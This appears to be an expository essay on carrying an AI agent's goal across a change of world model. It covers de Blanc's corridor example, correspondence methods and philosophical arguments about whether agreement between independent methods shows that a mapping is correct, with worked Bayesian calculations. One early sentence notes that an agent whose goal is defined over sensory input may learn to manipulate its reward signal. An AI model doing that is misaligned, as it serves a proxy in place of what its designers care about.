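# Agreement between independent correspondence methods as evidence that a mapping is correct

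## Carrying a goal from one world model to another

An agent that plans ahead needs a world model, which is the set of states, transitions and observations it uses to predict its environment. It also needs a goal, which designers usually state in terms of that model. If the agent replaces the model with a better one, the goal may refer to things that the new model does not contain. Keeping the goal then requires a mapping, a rule that assigns the states or concepts of one model to those of the other.

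Researchers in robotics, machine translation and image processing have built correspondence methods, which take two models or representations and return a mapping between them. These methods do not always return the same mapping, and usually nobody has a reference mapping, one accepted as correct, to score them against. People can still compare the methods with each other. If two methods that work differently return the same mapping, that looks like a reason to believe it is correct.

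The moment when an agent replaces its world model is called an ontological crisis ("ontology" is another word for world model). The *ontological crisis* page on LessWrong, a discussion forum, gives a human example: a believer loses faith in God, and motivations that came from a religious view of life become obsolete or even nonsensical. The standard treatment for artificial agents is Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). Its opening example is an agent that uses classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on the movement of atoms, but atoms are not clearly defined objects in a quantum model, which may not include them at all. The agent's utility function, which scores how good each state is, accepts only classical states, so once the agent adopts the quantum model, the function gives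 no score to any state the agent believes in.

One option is to define the goal over the agent's sensory inputs, which stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about changes in the environment, and a reward signal is only a proxy for those changes, which the agent may learn to manipulate. So the goal has to refer to the world, and someone has to translate it into the new model's terms.

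### The corridor

In de Blanc's small worked example, an agent believes that it is in a corridor with four positions. It can step left or right, and stepping into an end wall leaves it where it is. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so the four positions have utilities 0, 0, 0 and 1. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions.

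De Blanc looks for a mapping φ from the new model back to the old one. This direction is convenient because the old utility function U takes old states as input. φ gives each new state an old counterpart, and the new state gets that counterpart's utility, which defines a utility function U∘φ on the new states. φ may also be probabilistic, assigning each new state a probability distribution over old states. The new state then gets the average of their utilities, weighted by probability.

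De Blanc wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how their states are labelled. If the models have identical structure, φ should be an exact one-to-one match (an isomorphism), and if they are nearly identical, it should nearly be one. He expects them to be nearly identical because both describe the same reality and so should resemble each other. That is easy to accept for the corridor, but it is a much larger assumption for the step from classical to quantum physics.

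To turn this into something a computer can minimise, he adds a second map φ⁻¹ from old states to new ones (despite the name it need not be a true inverse) and asks that each model be able to simulate the other. Start in a new state, translate it into the old model, take an action there, translate the outcome back: the result should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold with the models swapped. Translated states should also lead to the right observations. In symbols, with T₀ˣ and T₁ˣ for the tables of transition probabilities under action x in the old and new models, and A₀ and A₁ for the tables of observation probabilities, φ and φ⁻¹ should minimise

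Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence summed over the columns of the tables. It is zero when two probability distributions are the same, and it grows as the approximation gives less probability to what actually happens. (De Blanc's printed formula has an extra factor in the two observation terms, which the sizes of the tables do not allow. The version here follows his description in words.)

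His best result for φ was this:

| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

φ maps the new ends to the old ends and splits the new middle position about evenly between the two old inner ones. Composing U with φ gives utility 1 to the new right end and 0 everywhere else. De Blanc checks this against intuition, the only reference mapping he has. He allows that the agent might instead stand one step short of the right end, though this stretches plausibility a bit.

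The fit cannot be perfect. A step left changes nothing at new 1, and old 1 is the only old position where that is true, so new 1 must map to old 1. Stepping right from there forces new 2 onto old 2, new 3 onto old 3, and both new 4 and new 5 onto old 4. But a step left from new 5 leads to new 4, while a step left from old 4 leads to old 3, so the match breaks. Starting from the right-hand wall fails in the mirror-image way. De Blanc's φ is a compromise between counting from the left and counting from the right, and the resulting error appears in the middle. For a step right from new 2, the new model predicts new 3 with certainty, while the detour through the old model gives new 3 a probability of only 0.283 and puts most of the rest on new 4. De Blanc remarks that mapping to the other model and back nearly recovers the starting information. This holds for the two ends, but the new middle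 position returns to itself with a probability of only 0.276.

He found φ by hill-climbing, which makes small changes to the numbers and keeps those that lower the total. From random starting values, the search ended in several different local optima, solutions that no small change improves even though a better one may exist elsewhere. The table shows the best of ten runs. The answer therefore depended on the starting values even with one method, one fixed criterion and only nine states in all.

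### Where mappings come from

Half of de Blanc's criterion belongs to a large family of methods that match transitions, the way states follow one another under actions. The ideal is a homomorphism between Markov decision processes (world models with actions and rewards, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action). *Plannable Approximations to MDP Homomorphisms* (2020) defines it as a function on states together with functions on actions that preserve the structure of the process. *Homomorphic Mappings for Value-Preserving State Aggregation in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) specifies that the probability of moving to an abstract state must equal the total probability of moving to the detailed states it stands for.

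All of this assumes that the two models share their dynamics, at least where it matters. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Domain Adaptive Imitation Learning*, learned state and action maps from demonstrations of the same tasks by differently built agents, without knowing which moments in the demonstrations corresponded. Their maps need to preserve dynamics only along optimal behaviour. Even so, some pairs of models have no such map. If a task requires joints that a human has and a robot lacks, the human's states have no meaningful counterpart in the robot. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Domain Policy Optimization via Bellman Consistency and Hybrid Critics*, object that existing methods of this family assume the domains are similar enough and offer no performance guarantees. They instead learn the mapping with the help of rewards from the new domain. That is sensible in robotics,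 but an agent in an ontological crisis cannot do it, because it has no reward in the new model.

Other methods match observations. They look for a mapping under which the old model, given translated states, produces the same sensor readings or data as the new one, and they assume that a given reading means the same thing in both. In the corridor, this determines the mapping for the ends but not for the inner positions, which all look alike. Each of the three new inner positions could map to either of the two old ones, so eight mappings get a perfect score. The same problem occurs at scale. In *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment*, Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues (2026) describe translators from handwritten to printed digits that can reproduce the overall distribution of printed digits exactly and still turn a 2 into a 9.

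Some concepts have a more hopeful result. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents whose models predict the same observations but explain them with different hidden variables. They study two parts of the world that both agents predict alike and whose interactions both models fully explain. They prove that the first agent can be sure its variable is a function of the other's, whatever the other's model looks like inside, if and only if two conditions hold. Knowing the variable must make the two parts independent of each other, and each part alone must be enough to determine the variable. Their example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium, since any sizeable chunk of the gas gives the same reading and distant chunks are otherwise unrelated. The theorem therefore guarantees that a translation exists for the agent with the temperature goal, but it doesn't show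 how to find it, and not every pair of observables has such a variable.

A neural network's states are often embeddings, which are long lists of numbers in which similar things get similar lists. Two networks use unrelated coordinates, but the distances and angles between items may be much the same in both, and a third family of methods matches this geometry. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, translated between text-embedding models without any known pairs. Their system, vec2vec, learns translations that resemble the target model's real embeddings, return to the original when translated back, and preserve the relations between items. Its output reached a cosine similarity of up to 0.96 with the correct target (1 means the same direction). They kept the best of several training runs because this kind of training is unstable.

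The mapping depends on the two geometries being alike, and those of images and text are only roughly alike. Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, grouped the embeddings on each side into clusters, matched the clusters by their mutual similarities, and then refined the match item by item. They scored the result by the fraction of candidates that lie closer than the true match, which is 0.5 for random guessing and 0 for a perfect mapping. Their average on a standard set of captioned photographs was 0.154, compared with 0.0006 for a model trained on 400 million image-text pairs, while vec2vec stayed near chance on most combinations. The method found the right kind of scene but often missed the particular picture. The similarity of the two geometries predicts quite well whether the mapping will succeed, but the usual measures of that similarity require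 matched items, so an agent without any cannot reliably tell in advance whether its mapping will work. Because nobody can tell which run is best without known matches, Schnaus and colleagues report the average of their runs in one comparison where earlier work had reported the best.

The last family of methods starts from a few known pairs, called anchors, and extends them to everything else. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, describe each item by its similarity to every anchor, so that items from both networks are described in the same terms. With 300 anchors, this raised the average similarity between two independently built English embeddings of the same word from 0.01 to 0.86, across some 20,000 shared words. The method assumes that angles between items are the same in both spaces and that the anchors are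 correctly paired. *Latent Space Translation via Semantic Alignment* (2023) states that an anchor and its partner must represent the same high-level concept. Shrestha and colleagues prove that adding one correct pair to observation matching is enough to identify the true mapping if each input feature influences the output in a suitably sparse pattern, though they used up to ten pairs in their image experiments. But known pairs are already a small part of a reference mapping, and it is not obvious who would supply them in an ontological crisis.

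The families of methods overlap, so two methods with different names may well share an ingredient. De Blanc's criterion adds transition terms to observation terms, Shrestha and colleagues add a pair to observation matching, and the geometric method of Schnaus and colleagues accepts pairs when they are available.

### Measuring agreement

Agreement is the degree to which two methods return the same mapping, measured without a reference mapping. The direct measure is the share of new states that both mappings match to the same old state. If the mappings are probabilistic, one can compute the overlap between their distributions over old states for each new state, then average over the new states.

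The other way is to translate the goal with each mapping and compare the resulting utility functions. The two measures can give different results, as three possible mappings for the corridor show.

| New position | Middle goes left | Middle goes right | Count from left wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | old 1 | old 1 | old 1 |
| 2 | old 2 | old 2 | old 2 |
| 3 | old 2 | old 3 | old 3 |
| 4 | old 3 | old 3 | old 4 |
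| 5 | old 4 | old 4 | old 4 |
| Transferred utilities | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 |

The mapping that sends the middle position left and the one that sends it right agree on four positions out of five and transfer identical utilities, so an agent would behave the same under either. The mapping that sends the middle right also agrees on four positions out of five with the one that counts from the left wall, but their one disagreement could make an agent using the left-wall count stop one step short. De Blanc's φ, which splits the middle, has an agreement score of about 0.90 with each of the first two mappings and transfers the same utilities as both.

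Mappings that disagree about where a state goes can still give it the same utility under one goal and different utilities under another. Suppose the old utilities had been 0, 1, 2, 3, rising towards the right. Then the new middle position would be worth 1 if a mapping sends it left, 2 if a mapping sends it right, and about 1.5 under de Blanc's φ.

The numerical difference between two utility functions can also mislead. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that multiplying a reward function by a constant can put it arbitrarily far from the original without changing how it ranks policies (rules for choosing actions). A tiny reward function and its negative are numerically close but rank all policies in opposite orders. STARC distances therefore standardise reward functions first, removing differences in scale and other differences that never affect the ranking. One such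 difference is a bonus of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for each move from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function on states and γ is the discount on later rewards. Along a whole path these bonuses cancel, apart from an amount fixed by the starting state. The resulting distance gives upper and lower bounds on the worst-case loss from optimising one function when the other is the correct one. An earlier distance, EPIC, introduced in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020), bounds the loss for optimal policies, but Skalse and colleagues show that it gives neither of their bounds when any pair of policies may be compared. STARC distances require the environment's transition probabilities, which the new model supplies here because both transferred utility functions are defined on it.

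Both kinds of agreement can be measured without knowing the correct mapping. How strongly high agreement suggests that a mapping is correct depends largely on whether the methods are independent, meaning that, whatever the right answer is, a mistake by one method doesn't make the same mistake by the other more likely. The methods may instead share a bias, where a common assumption, data source or design pushes them towards the same answer whether or not it is right. Any calculation of how much evidence agreement provides has to allow for both possibilities.

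The corridor example shows how methods can share a bias. Suppose the designers wanted the agent at the right end because a charger stands there, three steps from the left wall, and the newly discovered position lies beyond it. In the old model, "the right end" and "the charger" were the same position, so the designers did not have to specify which they meant. In the new model they are different, and the mapping the designers would accept sends new 4 to old 4. A method that matches observations will never return this mapping, because new 4 does not look like an end. De Blanc's criterion gives it an infinite penalty for the same reason. A method that extends from known pairs will also miss it if its starting pairs are the two ends. All three would then produce identical transferred utilities, which would lead the agent to walk past the charger and stand against the wall.

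## Arguments from scientific practice for and against convergence

Scientists relied on agreement between different methods long before correspondence methods existed, and philosophers of science have argued for about sixty years over when this is justified. Philosophers call a result robust if different methods keep producing it. Most of their arguments also apply to mappings, though some are weaker there.

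### The argument from coincidence

The population biologist Richard Levins started the modern debate in 1966. Every ecosystem model contains simplifications known to be false, so a result may come from those simplifications and not from the biology. Levins proposed treating the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. If they all give a similar result, it probably depends on the shared assumption. As he put it, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". The usual example is that, in many predator-prey models, a poison that kills both species increases the prey and reduces the predators.

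In 1981 the philosopher William Wimsatt extended the idea to instruments, experiments and any other means of finding something out. Schupbach (2018), in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, reports his calculation. Suppose that each of n methods misleads with probability p and that their failures are independent. Then all of them mislead at once with probability pⁿ, so three methods that each fail 30% of the time fail together only 2.7% of the time. (This is not yet the probability that an agreed result is wrong, which also depends on how plausible the result was beforehand.)

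Philosophers' favourite case is the physicist Jean Perrin's argument for the existence of atoms. Perrin collected thirteen ways of measuring Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance. Some used the jittering of tiny grains in a liquid, and others used radioactive decay or the blue of the sky. The values in his book *Les Atomes* (1913) run from about 6.0 to 7.5 × 10²³, and the modern value is 6.02 × 10²³. If matter had no molecules, there would be no reason for such different calculations to give similar numbers. Suppose a worthless method could give any value within a tenfold range, with equal chances on a logarithmic scale. Thirteen independent methods of this kind would agree as closely as Perrin's less than once in a hundred billion tries.

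That figure rules out luck but not a shared error. Perrin's four estimates from jittering grains were all between 8% and 15% too high, so they were closer to each other than to the true value.

The argument also requires many possible wrong answers. There are 1,024 ways to assign the five new corridor positions to the four old ones, so two methods choosing at random would rarely pick the same one. But if both methods match observations, they choose among only the eight mappings that fit perfectly, and would agree by chance one time in eight. All eight transfer the same utilities, so the two methods would have to agree about the goal.

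### Agreement among models

Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober criticised Levins's proposal in 1993. Levins summarises their logic in *A Response to Orzack and Sober* (1993). If a scientist knows that one of the models is true, and every model implies the result, then the result is true. If all the models are false, their agreement doesn't make the result true. If nobody knows whether any of them is true, their agreement proves nothing. Orzack and Sober also pointed out that Levins's method makes the models dependent, since he requires them to share an assumption. These objections reflected a more general worry that his proposal offered scientists a way to confirm things without observing anything.

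Levins replied that his critics had the structure of the argument wrong, because most models are partly true and partly false. The models share a core, C, and differ in their other parts, V₁, V₂ and so on. If C combined with each V implies the result, then C implies the result whenever at least one V holds. If the Vs cover every possibility, C implies the result by itself. Scientists use observation both to choose the core and to test its predictions.

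Weisberg's *Robustness Analysis* (2006) made the reply more precise. On his account, the analysis produces a "robust theorem" stating that, other things being equal, the result follows if C holds. He argued that whatever justifies scientists in using that kind of model also gives the theorem some confirmation, even without direct evidence for it. It is not very clear how much support this provides. But the reply does narrow the claim to the defensible one that agreement supports the step from C to the result, while the evidence for C has to come from elsewhere.

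In the charger example, the three methods share the assumption that the goal refers to the end of the corridor. Their agreement therefore supports the claim that the agent should go to new 5 if the designers meant the end. That claim is true, but it doesn't help designers who wanted the agent to go to the charger.

*The epistemic value of independent lies* (Harris, 2021) uses bathroom scales to show how agreement among empirical procedures differs from agreement among models with false assumptions. Suppose that several scales from different manufacturers all read 300 pounds. It would be a remarkable coincidence if each had a different fault and all the faults produced the same number. If the person does weigh 300 pounds, the agreement is no coincidence, because the weight causes the readings. Nothing similar connects the truth of a conclusion to the output of several models with false assumptions.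 Their agreement would be just as puzzling if the conclusion were true, unless there is also an explanation of why these particular models should get it right.

Correspondence methods that all process the same pair of world models are mostly like Harris's models. The methods take no new readings of the world, and each computes something from the same inputs under its own assumption about what a good mapping preserves. The methods resemble scales in one respect, since the two world models are real objects with a definite structure, and several methods can measure, say, how well any mapping preserves the transitions. However, the designers' intentions may not appear in either model. Agreement between methods becomes more like agreement between experiments when the methods use separate data, such as fresh observations or known pairs from different people.

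### Which kind of independence

Triangulation is the use of several methods with different weaknesses to test one conclusion. *Evidential Diversity and the Triangulation of Phenomena* (Kuorikoski and Marchionni, 2016) defends it as a way of controlling the errors of particular methods. The paper limits this claim to inferences from data to a phenomenon, which concern whether an effect is real or produced by the way it was measured. If two methods work through different causal processes, a disturbance in one should not affect the other, and a bias in one should not make an error in the other more likely. Agreement is then hard to explain unless the effect is real. Researchers have to find out case by case whether their methods share errors, and agreement gives more or less support depending on how independent the methods are.

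Whether two methods are independent depends on the question they are used to answer. Kuorikoski and Marchionni give the example of two brain imaging techniques, fMRI, which tracks oxygen in the blood, and MEG, which tracks the tiny currents that neurons produce. The two are fairly independent as evidence about which area of the brain is active, but not about which mental function the activity serves, because both rely on the same hypotheses about where functions are located. Similarly, transition matching and observation matching may be fairly independent evidence about which new state behaves like old state 4, and still share every error about which state the designers want.

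Researchers can also check a method without a complete theory of it, as they did in brain imaging. They became convinced that fMRI works after they stimulated a macaque's brain directly and saw the expected change in the images. The equivalent test for a correspondence method would be to alter a world model in a known way and see whether the mapping changes as it should.

Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, argue that methods need more than ontic independence, which means relying on different materials or theories. Many philosophers had assumed that this was enough. Two results are guaranteed to support a hypothesis more strongly together than either does alone if each favours the hypothesis and they are conditionally independent. Conditional independence means that, once we know whether the hypothesis is true, learning one result doesn't change the probability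 of the other.

A murder case shows how one of the two kinds of independence can hold without the other. Half the suspects are from La Jolla, a district of San Diego. The murderer left a blond hair and some type A blood.

| | Suspects from La Jolla | Other suspects |
|---|---|---|
| Blond hair | 60% | 40% |
| Type A blood | 60% | 40% |
| Both | 20% | 40% |

In one murder example, the results of a hair analysis and a blood test each raise the probability that the murderer is from La Jolla from 50% to 60%, but together they lower it to a third. The two techniques are unrelated, so the problem comes from how the two traits combine among the suspects. Two correspondence methods could have the same problem if each favoured correct mappings but they tended to agree on wrong ones. Stegenga and Menon don't suggest that such cases are common, only that using different techniques does not rule them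 out.

A more familiar failure is a bottleneck, a single questionable step that all the evidence depends on. In the 1950s and 1960s, biologists using several techniques saw a new structure inside bacteria, which they named the mesosome. Most biologists later concluded that sample preparation had created it. In 1944 Oswald Avery and colleagues published six kinds of evidence that DNA is the substance that passes hereditary traits between bacteria. Critics objected that all six came from analysing the same purified extract, which could have contained up to 5% protein without any test detecting it. Avery's conclusion was correct, but because of this bottleneck the six results supported it less than six independent results would have.

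Correspondence methods all take the same pair of world models as input. If the old model left out the charger, every method that works from it will miss the charger too. A shared input is harmless when there is very good reason to trust it, as Stegenga and Menon say of well-established physical theories. But an agent in an ontological crisis has less reason to trust its old model, because it has just found out that the model was wrong about something.

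### Ruling out rival explanations

Schupbach thinks the search for independence is a mistake because it doesn't describe what scientists do. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains moving about in water. He first suspected that the unusual shape of that plant's pollen caused the motion. He then tried other pollens and eventually inorganic powders, and they all moved too. These experiments were nearly identical, and a fault in one, such as a current in the water, would probably have affected the others. They fail every test of independence, yet each made it more reasonable to conclude, as Perrin later did, that the liquid's molecules cause the motion.

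In Schupbach's account, a new method helps when it can rule out a rival explanation that the earlier results left standing. Let H be the favoured explanation of the agreement so far and H′ a rival. The new method discriminates between them if H would strongly explain its agreeing with the earlier methods and H′ would strongly explain its disagreeing. He measures how strongly a hypothesis h explains a piece of evidence e with

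ℰ(e, h) = [Pr(h | e) − Pr(h | ¬e)] / [Pr(h | e) + Pr(h | ¬e)],

which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher the more h leads one to expect e. If H and H′ both explain the earlier results and compete with each other, and the discriminating method then agrees, the probability of H must rise. When Brown turned to inorganic powder, the rival was a vital force in living matter. That explanation predicted no motion, the powder moved anyway, and the rival was finished.

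The account helps in choosing methods to test a mapping. In the charger example, a rival explanation of the agreement is that all three methods treat the ends of the corridor as fixed points. A fourth method that also relies on the ends cannot test this explanation, no matter how different its mathematics is. A method that starts from the charger's location can test it, because it would map new 4 to old 4 and correctly break the agreement.

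However, the account works only if somebody has thought of the rival explanation. Kuorikoski and Marchionni accept elimination as a useful strategy but regard triangulation as a separate one. Changing the pollen guards against one suspected error, whereas using a very different procedure, as Perrin did for Avogadro's number, also guards against errors nobody has thought of. Someone choosing a second correspondence method has reason to want both kinds of protection.

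### Harris and Lehtinen on shared assumptions

Harris used the scales to begin a longer argument against a 2010 paper by Kuorikoski, Aki Lehtinen and Marchionni, which had defended agreement among economic models by appeal to independence. They proposed that, given that a result is correct, whether one model yields it should be independent of whether another does. Harris replies that this can't be so if the models share a core, because learning that the first model yields the result then gives someone a new reason to expect it from the second. The problem doesn't arise with scales, since everyone already knew that scales measure weight.

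Harris then tries a weaker condition, which assumes we already know that the result depends on the core. One model's success is then weaker evidence that the next will succeed or fail, but it is usually still some evidence. Most models share other simplifications besides the core. Where they differ, they often give competing descriptions of the same thing, such as how quickly predators catch prey. If one model succeeds, that is some reason to think its description is the good one, and so to expect less of the other. Harris concludes that most cases of agreement among models, and perhaps all of them, lack the required independence.

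The same objection applies to correspondence methods. If transition matching maps the new right end to the old right end, observation matching probably will too, because both use the walls. The dependence is even stronger when two methods share a component, as de Blanc's criterion and pure observation matching do.

In his reply, *Derivational Robustness and Independence*, Lehtinen agrees that the 2010 condition fails and that agreement among models doesn't by itself show that their result is true, but he denies that a smaller gain in confidence needs any such condition. If a result follows from the core together with assumption A₁, and also from the core together with A₂, it doesn't need A₁. Anyone who suspected that A₁ was responsible for the result can drop that suspicion entirely, and the stronger it was, the more they have learned. High confidence in the result is much harder to get,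 because every assumption in the family of models must be either true or shown to be unnecessary. If A₁ and A₂ share a false component, the result may depend on it.

This seems to describe fairly well what agreement between correspondence methods can do. If a mapping stays the same when researchers replace the Kullback-Leibler divergence with another measure of error, the choice of measure was not responsible for it. If it also stays the same when they replace transitions with geometry, the use of transitions was not responsible either. But agreement cannot rule out that the mapping results from something all the methods share, including the two world models. Lehtinen himself notes that, strictly speaking, researchers learn about the models and not about reality.

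### Hudson's objection

Hudson (2026), in *Convergence Arguments in the Philosophy of Science*, denies that reaching the same result by different procedures has any advantage. Part of his case is a reduction to absurdity. Given that a claim is true, he argues, the chance that a procedure reports it depends only on how reliable that procedure is, so earlier reports make no difference. But this also applies to the same procedure repeated the next day, so trivial variations would satisfy conditional independence, and a scientist could push the probability of a claim towards its upper limit by repeating one mediocre experiment. Since science doesn't work like that, he concludes that conditional independence can't explain the value of diverse methods.

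The weak step is the assumption that earlier reports make no difference. It would hold if everyone knew exactly how reliable the procedure was, but usually nobody does. If one run of de Blanc's search finds the correct mapping, that suggests his criterion suits this pair of models, so a second run from new starting values is more likely to find it too. The runs are therefore dependent even given which mapping is correct. If the criterion is unsuitable, both runs may well make the same mistake. Kuorikoski and Marchionni had answered an earlier version of the objection along similar lines. Repeating one method gives independent evidence only if the method has no systematic error, and then repeating it is sensible, as when a pollster with an unbiased sample asks more people.

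Hudson makes a better argument with his licence plate example, adapted from the philosopher Wesley Salmon. Ten witnesses report the same six characters on a cab's plate, which they could hardly have done by guessing. Their agreement doesn't prove that the plate really carries those characters, because the driver may have a trick plate that displays a false number. The witnesses would still agree, since they have similar eyesight and all looked at the same display. Correspondence methods that work from the same two world models are in the same position as these witnesses.

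Agreement still has some value. Kuorikoski and Marchionni point out that a procedure can raise the probability of a claim without guaranteeing it, and trick plates are rare. But the value of agreement depends on how likely the shared input is to be misleading, and adding more methods that use the same input won't help anyone find that out.

Hudson's alternative is what he calls a coherence argument. Investigators use each procedure to establish a different property, rather than the same one, and see whether the properties fit together. For example, an object that tastes sweet, is white inside and crunches is probably an apple. Sixteenth-century Europeans could find several respectable reasons to believe that the Sun goes round the Earth, but different information, such as Galileo's observations of the phases of Venus, counted against that view.

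For a mapping, this would mean checking other things that should be true if the mapping is correct. Suppose the old model also records that the agent's battery fills up at the right end. A mapping that sends new 5 to old 4 then predicts that the battery fills at new 5, and one visit would show that it doesn't. This test could expose the error that all three methods share, which a fourth method of the same sort could not. But it works by adding new information, and it still relies on each procedure being reliable. A false account can also be coherent, and Hudson gives no way to calculate how much support a given amount of coherence provides.

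Schupbach's account avoids the charge of triviality. Repeating an experiment the next day helps rule out the explanation that the first result was a fluke. Once a few repeats have ruled that out, further ones eliminate no other rival explanation, so the probability stops rising. A small change to the experiment can still matter a great deal, but only if an explanation not yet ruled out predicts that the change will alter the result. The account also gives the right result in the cab example. An eleventh witness adds no evidence against the trick plate, because it would fool him too, but checking the vehicle's registration would. Hudson's wider point still stands, because eliminating other rivals does not rule out one that nobody has thought of or that no available method can test.

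Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, accepts that Schupbach's account fits experiments like Brown's, but doubts that it fits models that contradict each other. The truth of a result explains why models produce it only if the models are good enough to detect it, so the favoured explanation has to be that the result is true and both models are adequate, and not by luck. If the models contradict each other on something that matters, at most one can be adequate, so this explanation can't be true. If the contradiction doesn't matter, both models were bound to give the same result, and no rival explanation predicts that they would disagree.

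Many pairs of correspondence methods avoid this dilemma. A single mapping can preserve both transitions and observations, so a method that matches transitions and one that matches observations may both be adequate. But counting from the left wall conflicts with counting from the right wall, because the two methods put the extra position at opposite ends of the corridor. Both still map new 5 to old 4, and if one of the two methods had to be right, that assignment would be right too. In a similar case from Harris, exactly one person in a room witnessed a murder, and everyone in the room names the same suspect. Agreement is clearly good evidence there, but Schupbach's account doesn't explain why. Orzack and Sober's first case does, because it covers any set of models known to include a true one. For mappings, it is hard to know that the set includes a correct method.

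### What the cases can establish

Historical cases can refute general claims about convergence. The mesosome shows that agreement between several techniques doesn't guarantee truth, and Avery's work shows that a bottleneck in the evidence doesn't make the conclusion false. Perrin's measurements are the best counterexample to the view that agreement is worthless, but they don't settle the matter, because philosophers still disagree about which argument connects the measurements to his conclusion. According to Kuorikoski and Marchionni, for example, Hudson reads Perrin as relying on one main method and using the others to check it.

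Individual cases are much weaker evidence of how often methods that agree are correct. Philosophers discuss Perrin and the mesosome because later, better methods clearly settled both cases. A fair estimate would also have to count the agreements that nobody wrote about and those that nobody ever checked. An agent that has to choose a mapping today also cannot wait for later methods to settle whether it is correct.

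## How much agreement should raise confidence

In simple cases, probability theory shows how much more agreement is worth when the methods are independent.

### Two methods and 24 mappings

Suppose that the old and new models each have four states and that the correct mapping pairs them off one to one. There are then 24 candidate mappings (4 × 3 × 2 × 1), all equally likely at first. Two correspondence methods each return the correct mapping with probability 0.6. When either is wrong, it is equally likely to return any of the other 23. Most methods always give the same output for the same two models, so these probabilities are best read as frequencies over many pairs of models.

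Once the first method has returned a mapping, that mapping has a probability of 0.6. Now the second method returns it too. If the methods are conditionally independent, both return the correct mapping with a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Both are wrong with a probability of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, but they pick the same wrong mapping in only one of 23 such cases, which makes 0.007. By Bayes' rule, confidence in the agreed mapping should equal the share of agreements that are correct:

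0.36 / (0.36 + 0.007) ≈ 0.98.

If the methods had disagreed, the probability of each of their mappings would have fallen to 0.38.

Agreement is this strong because there are so many ways to be wrong. With N candidates and an error rate of p for each method, the confidence is

(1 − p)² / [(1 − p)² + p² / (N − 1)].

With only two candidates, agreement between the same two methods would give a probability of 0.69, because two wrong methods would always agree. With the corridor's 1,024 candidates, it would give 0.9996. The result also depends on how plausible the mapping was beforehand. If the agreed mapping had started with a probability of one in a thousand instead of one in 24, agreement would have raised it only to 0.54.

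Now suppose the methods share a default, such as pairing the states that look most alike. On a fraction s of model pairs, both return the default's answer, which is correct with probability 0.6. On the rest they work independently, as before. Each method is still right 60% of the time, so testing them one at a time would not reveal the shared default.

| Share s | Methods agree | Agree and are right | Agree and are wrong | Confidence after agreement |
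|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.7% | 36.0% | 0.7% | 0.98 |
| 0.2 | 49.4% | 40.8% | 8.6% | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 68.3% | 48.0% | 20.3% | 0.70 |
| 1 | 100% | 60.0% | 40.0% | 0.60 |

As s grows, the methods agree more often, and each agreement is weaker evidence that the mapping is correct. At s = 1, the second method copies the first, so their agreement adds no evidence.

The large number of possible wrong answers no longer gives much protection. At s = 0.2, the default causes more than nine tenths of the wrong agreements, and adding candidates would not reduce these. Even with infinitely many candidates, confidence would rise only from 0.83 to 0.84. Very little sharing is needed to matter, since the default causes half of the wrong agreements when s is only 0.017.

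Adding methods that share the same default can lower confidence. At s = 0.2, confidence in the mapping is 0.83 when two methods agree, 0.79 when three all agree, and 0.61 when ten all agree. Ten independent methods that are each right 60% of the time would almost never all agree, so if ten do agree, they are very probably following the default. Six of the ten returning one mapping while the other four scattered would be much better evidence, because the disagreement would show that the methods were not all following the default.

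### How often errors coincide

The usual way to describe dependence between two methods is their error correlation, ρ. Score each method 1 when it is wrong and 0 when it is right, and ρ is the ordinary correlation between the two scores. With error rates p₁ and p₂, the probability that both are wrong is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is what independent methods would give, and the second is the covariance of the scores. When the error rates are equal, the second term reduces to ρp(1 − p), the form *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) uses. In the example with 24 mappings, ρ equals s, so at s = 0.2 the probability that both methods are wrong is 0.16 + 0.2 × 0.24 = 0.208. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) models teams of AI agents in the same way, with one shared outcome on a fraction ρ of occasions and independent errors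 on the rest.

The probability that both methods are wrong is at most the smaller of their error rates, p₁ and p₂. It is at least p₁ + p₂ − 1, or zero if that is negative. Methods with error rates of 0.7 and 0.6 must therefore fail together at least 30% of the time. With error rates of 0.4 and 0.1, the probability can be anything from 0 to 0.1, and it would be 0.04 if the errors were independent. The upper limit also restricts ρ, the correlation between the errors, which cannot exceed 0.41 for this pair. At that seemingly moderate correlation, the weaker method is wrong every time the better one is.

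The formula measures how often both methods are wrong, not how often they choose the same wrong mapping. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) separates the two with a model in which a shared difficulty makes errors coincide and a shared attractor makes some of them identical. If ρ is 0.2 because some pairs of models are hard for both methods, but their wrong answers are still spread evenly over the 23 wrong mappings, agreement gives a confidence of 0.98, the same as for independent methods. If ρ is zero but two thirds of each method's errors fall on the same wrong mapping, agreement gives only 0.83, as in the earlier example where the methods shared a default on a fifth of the pairs.

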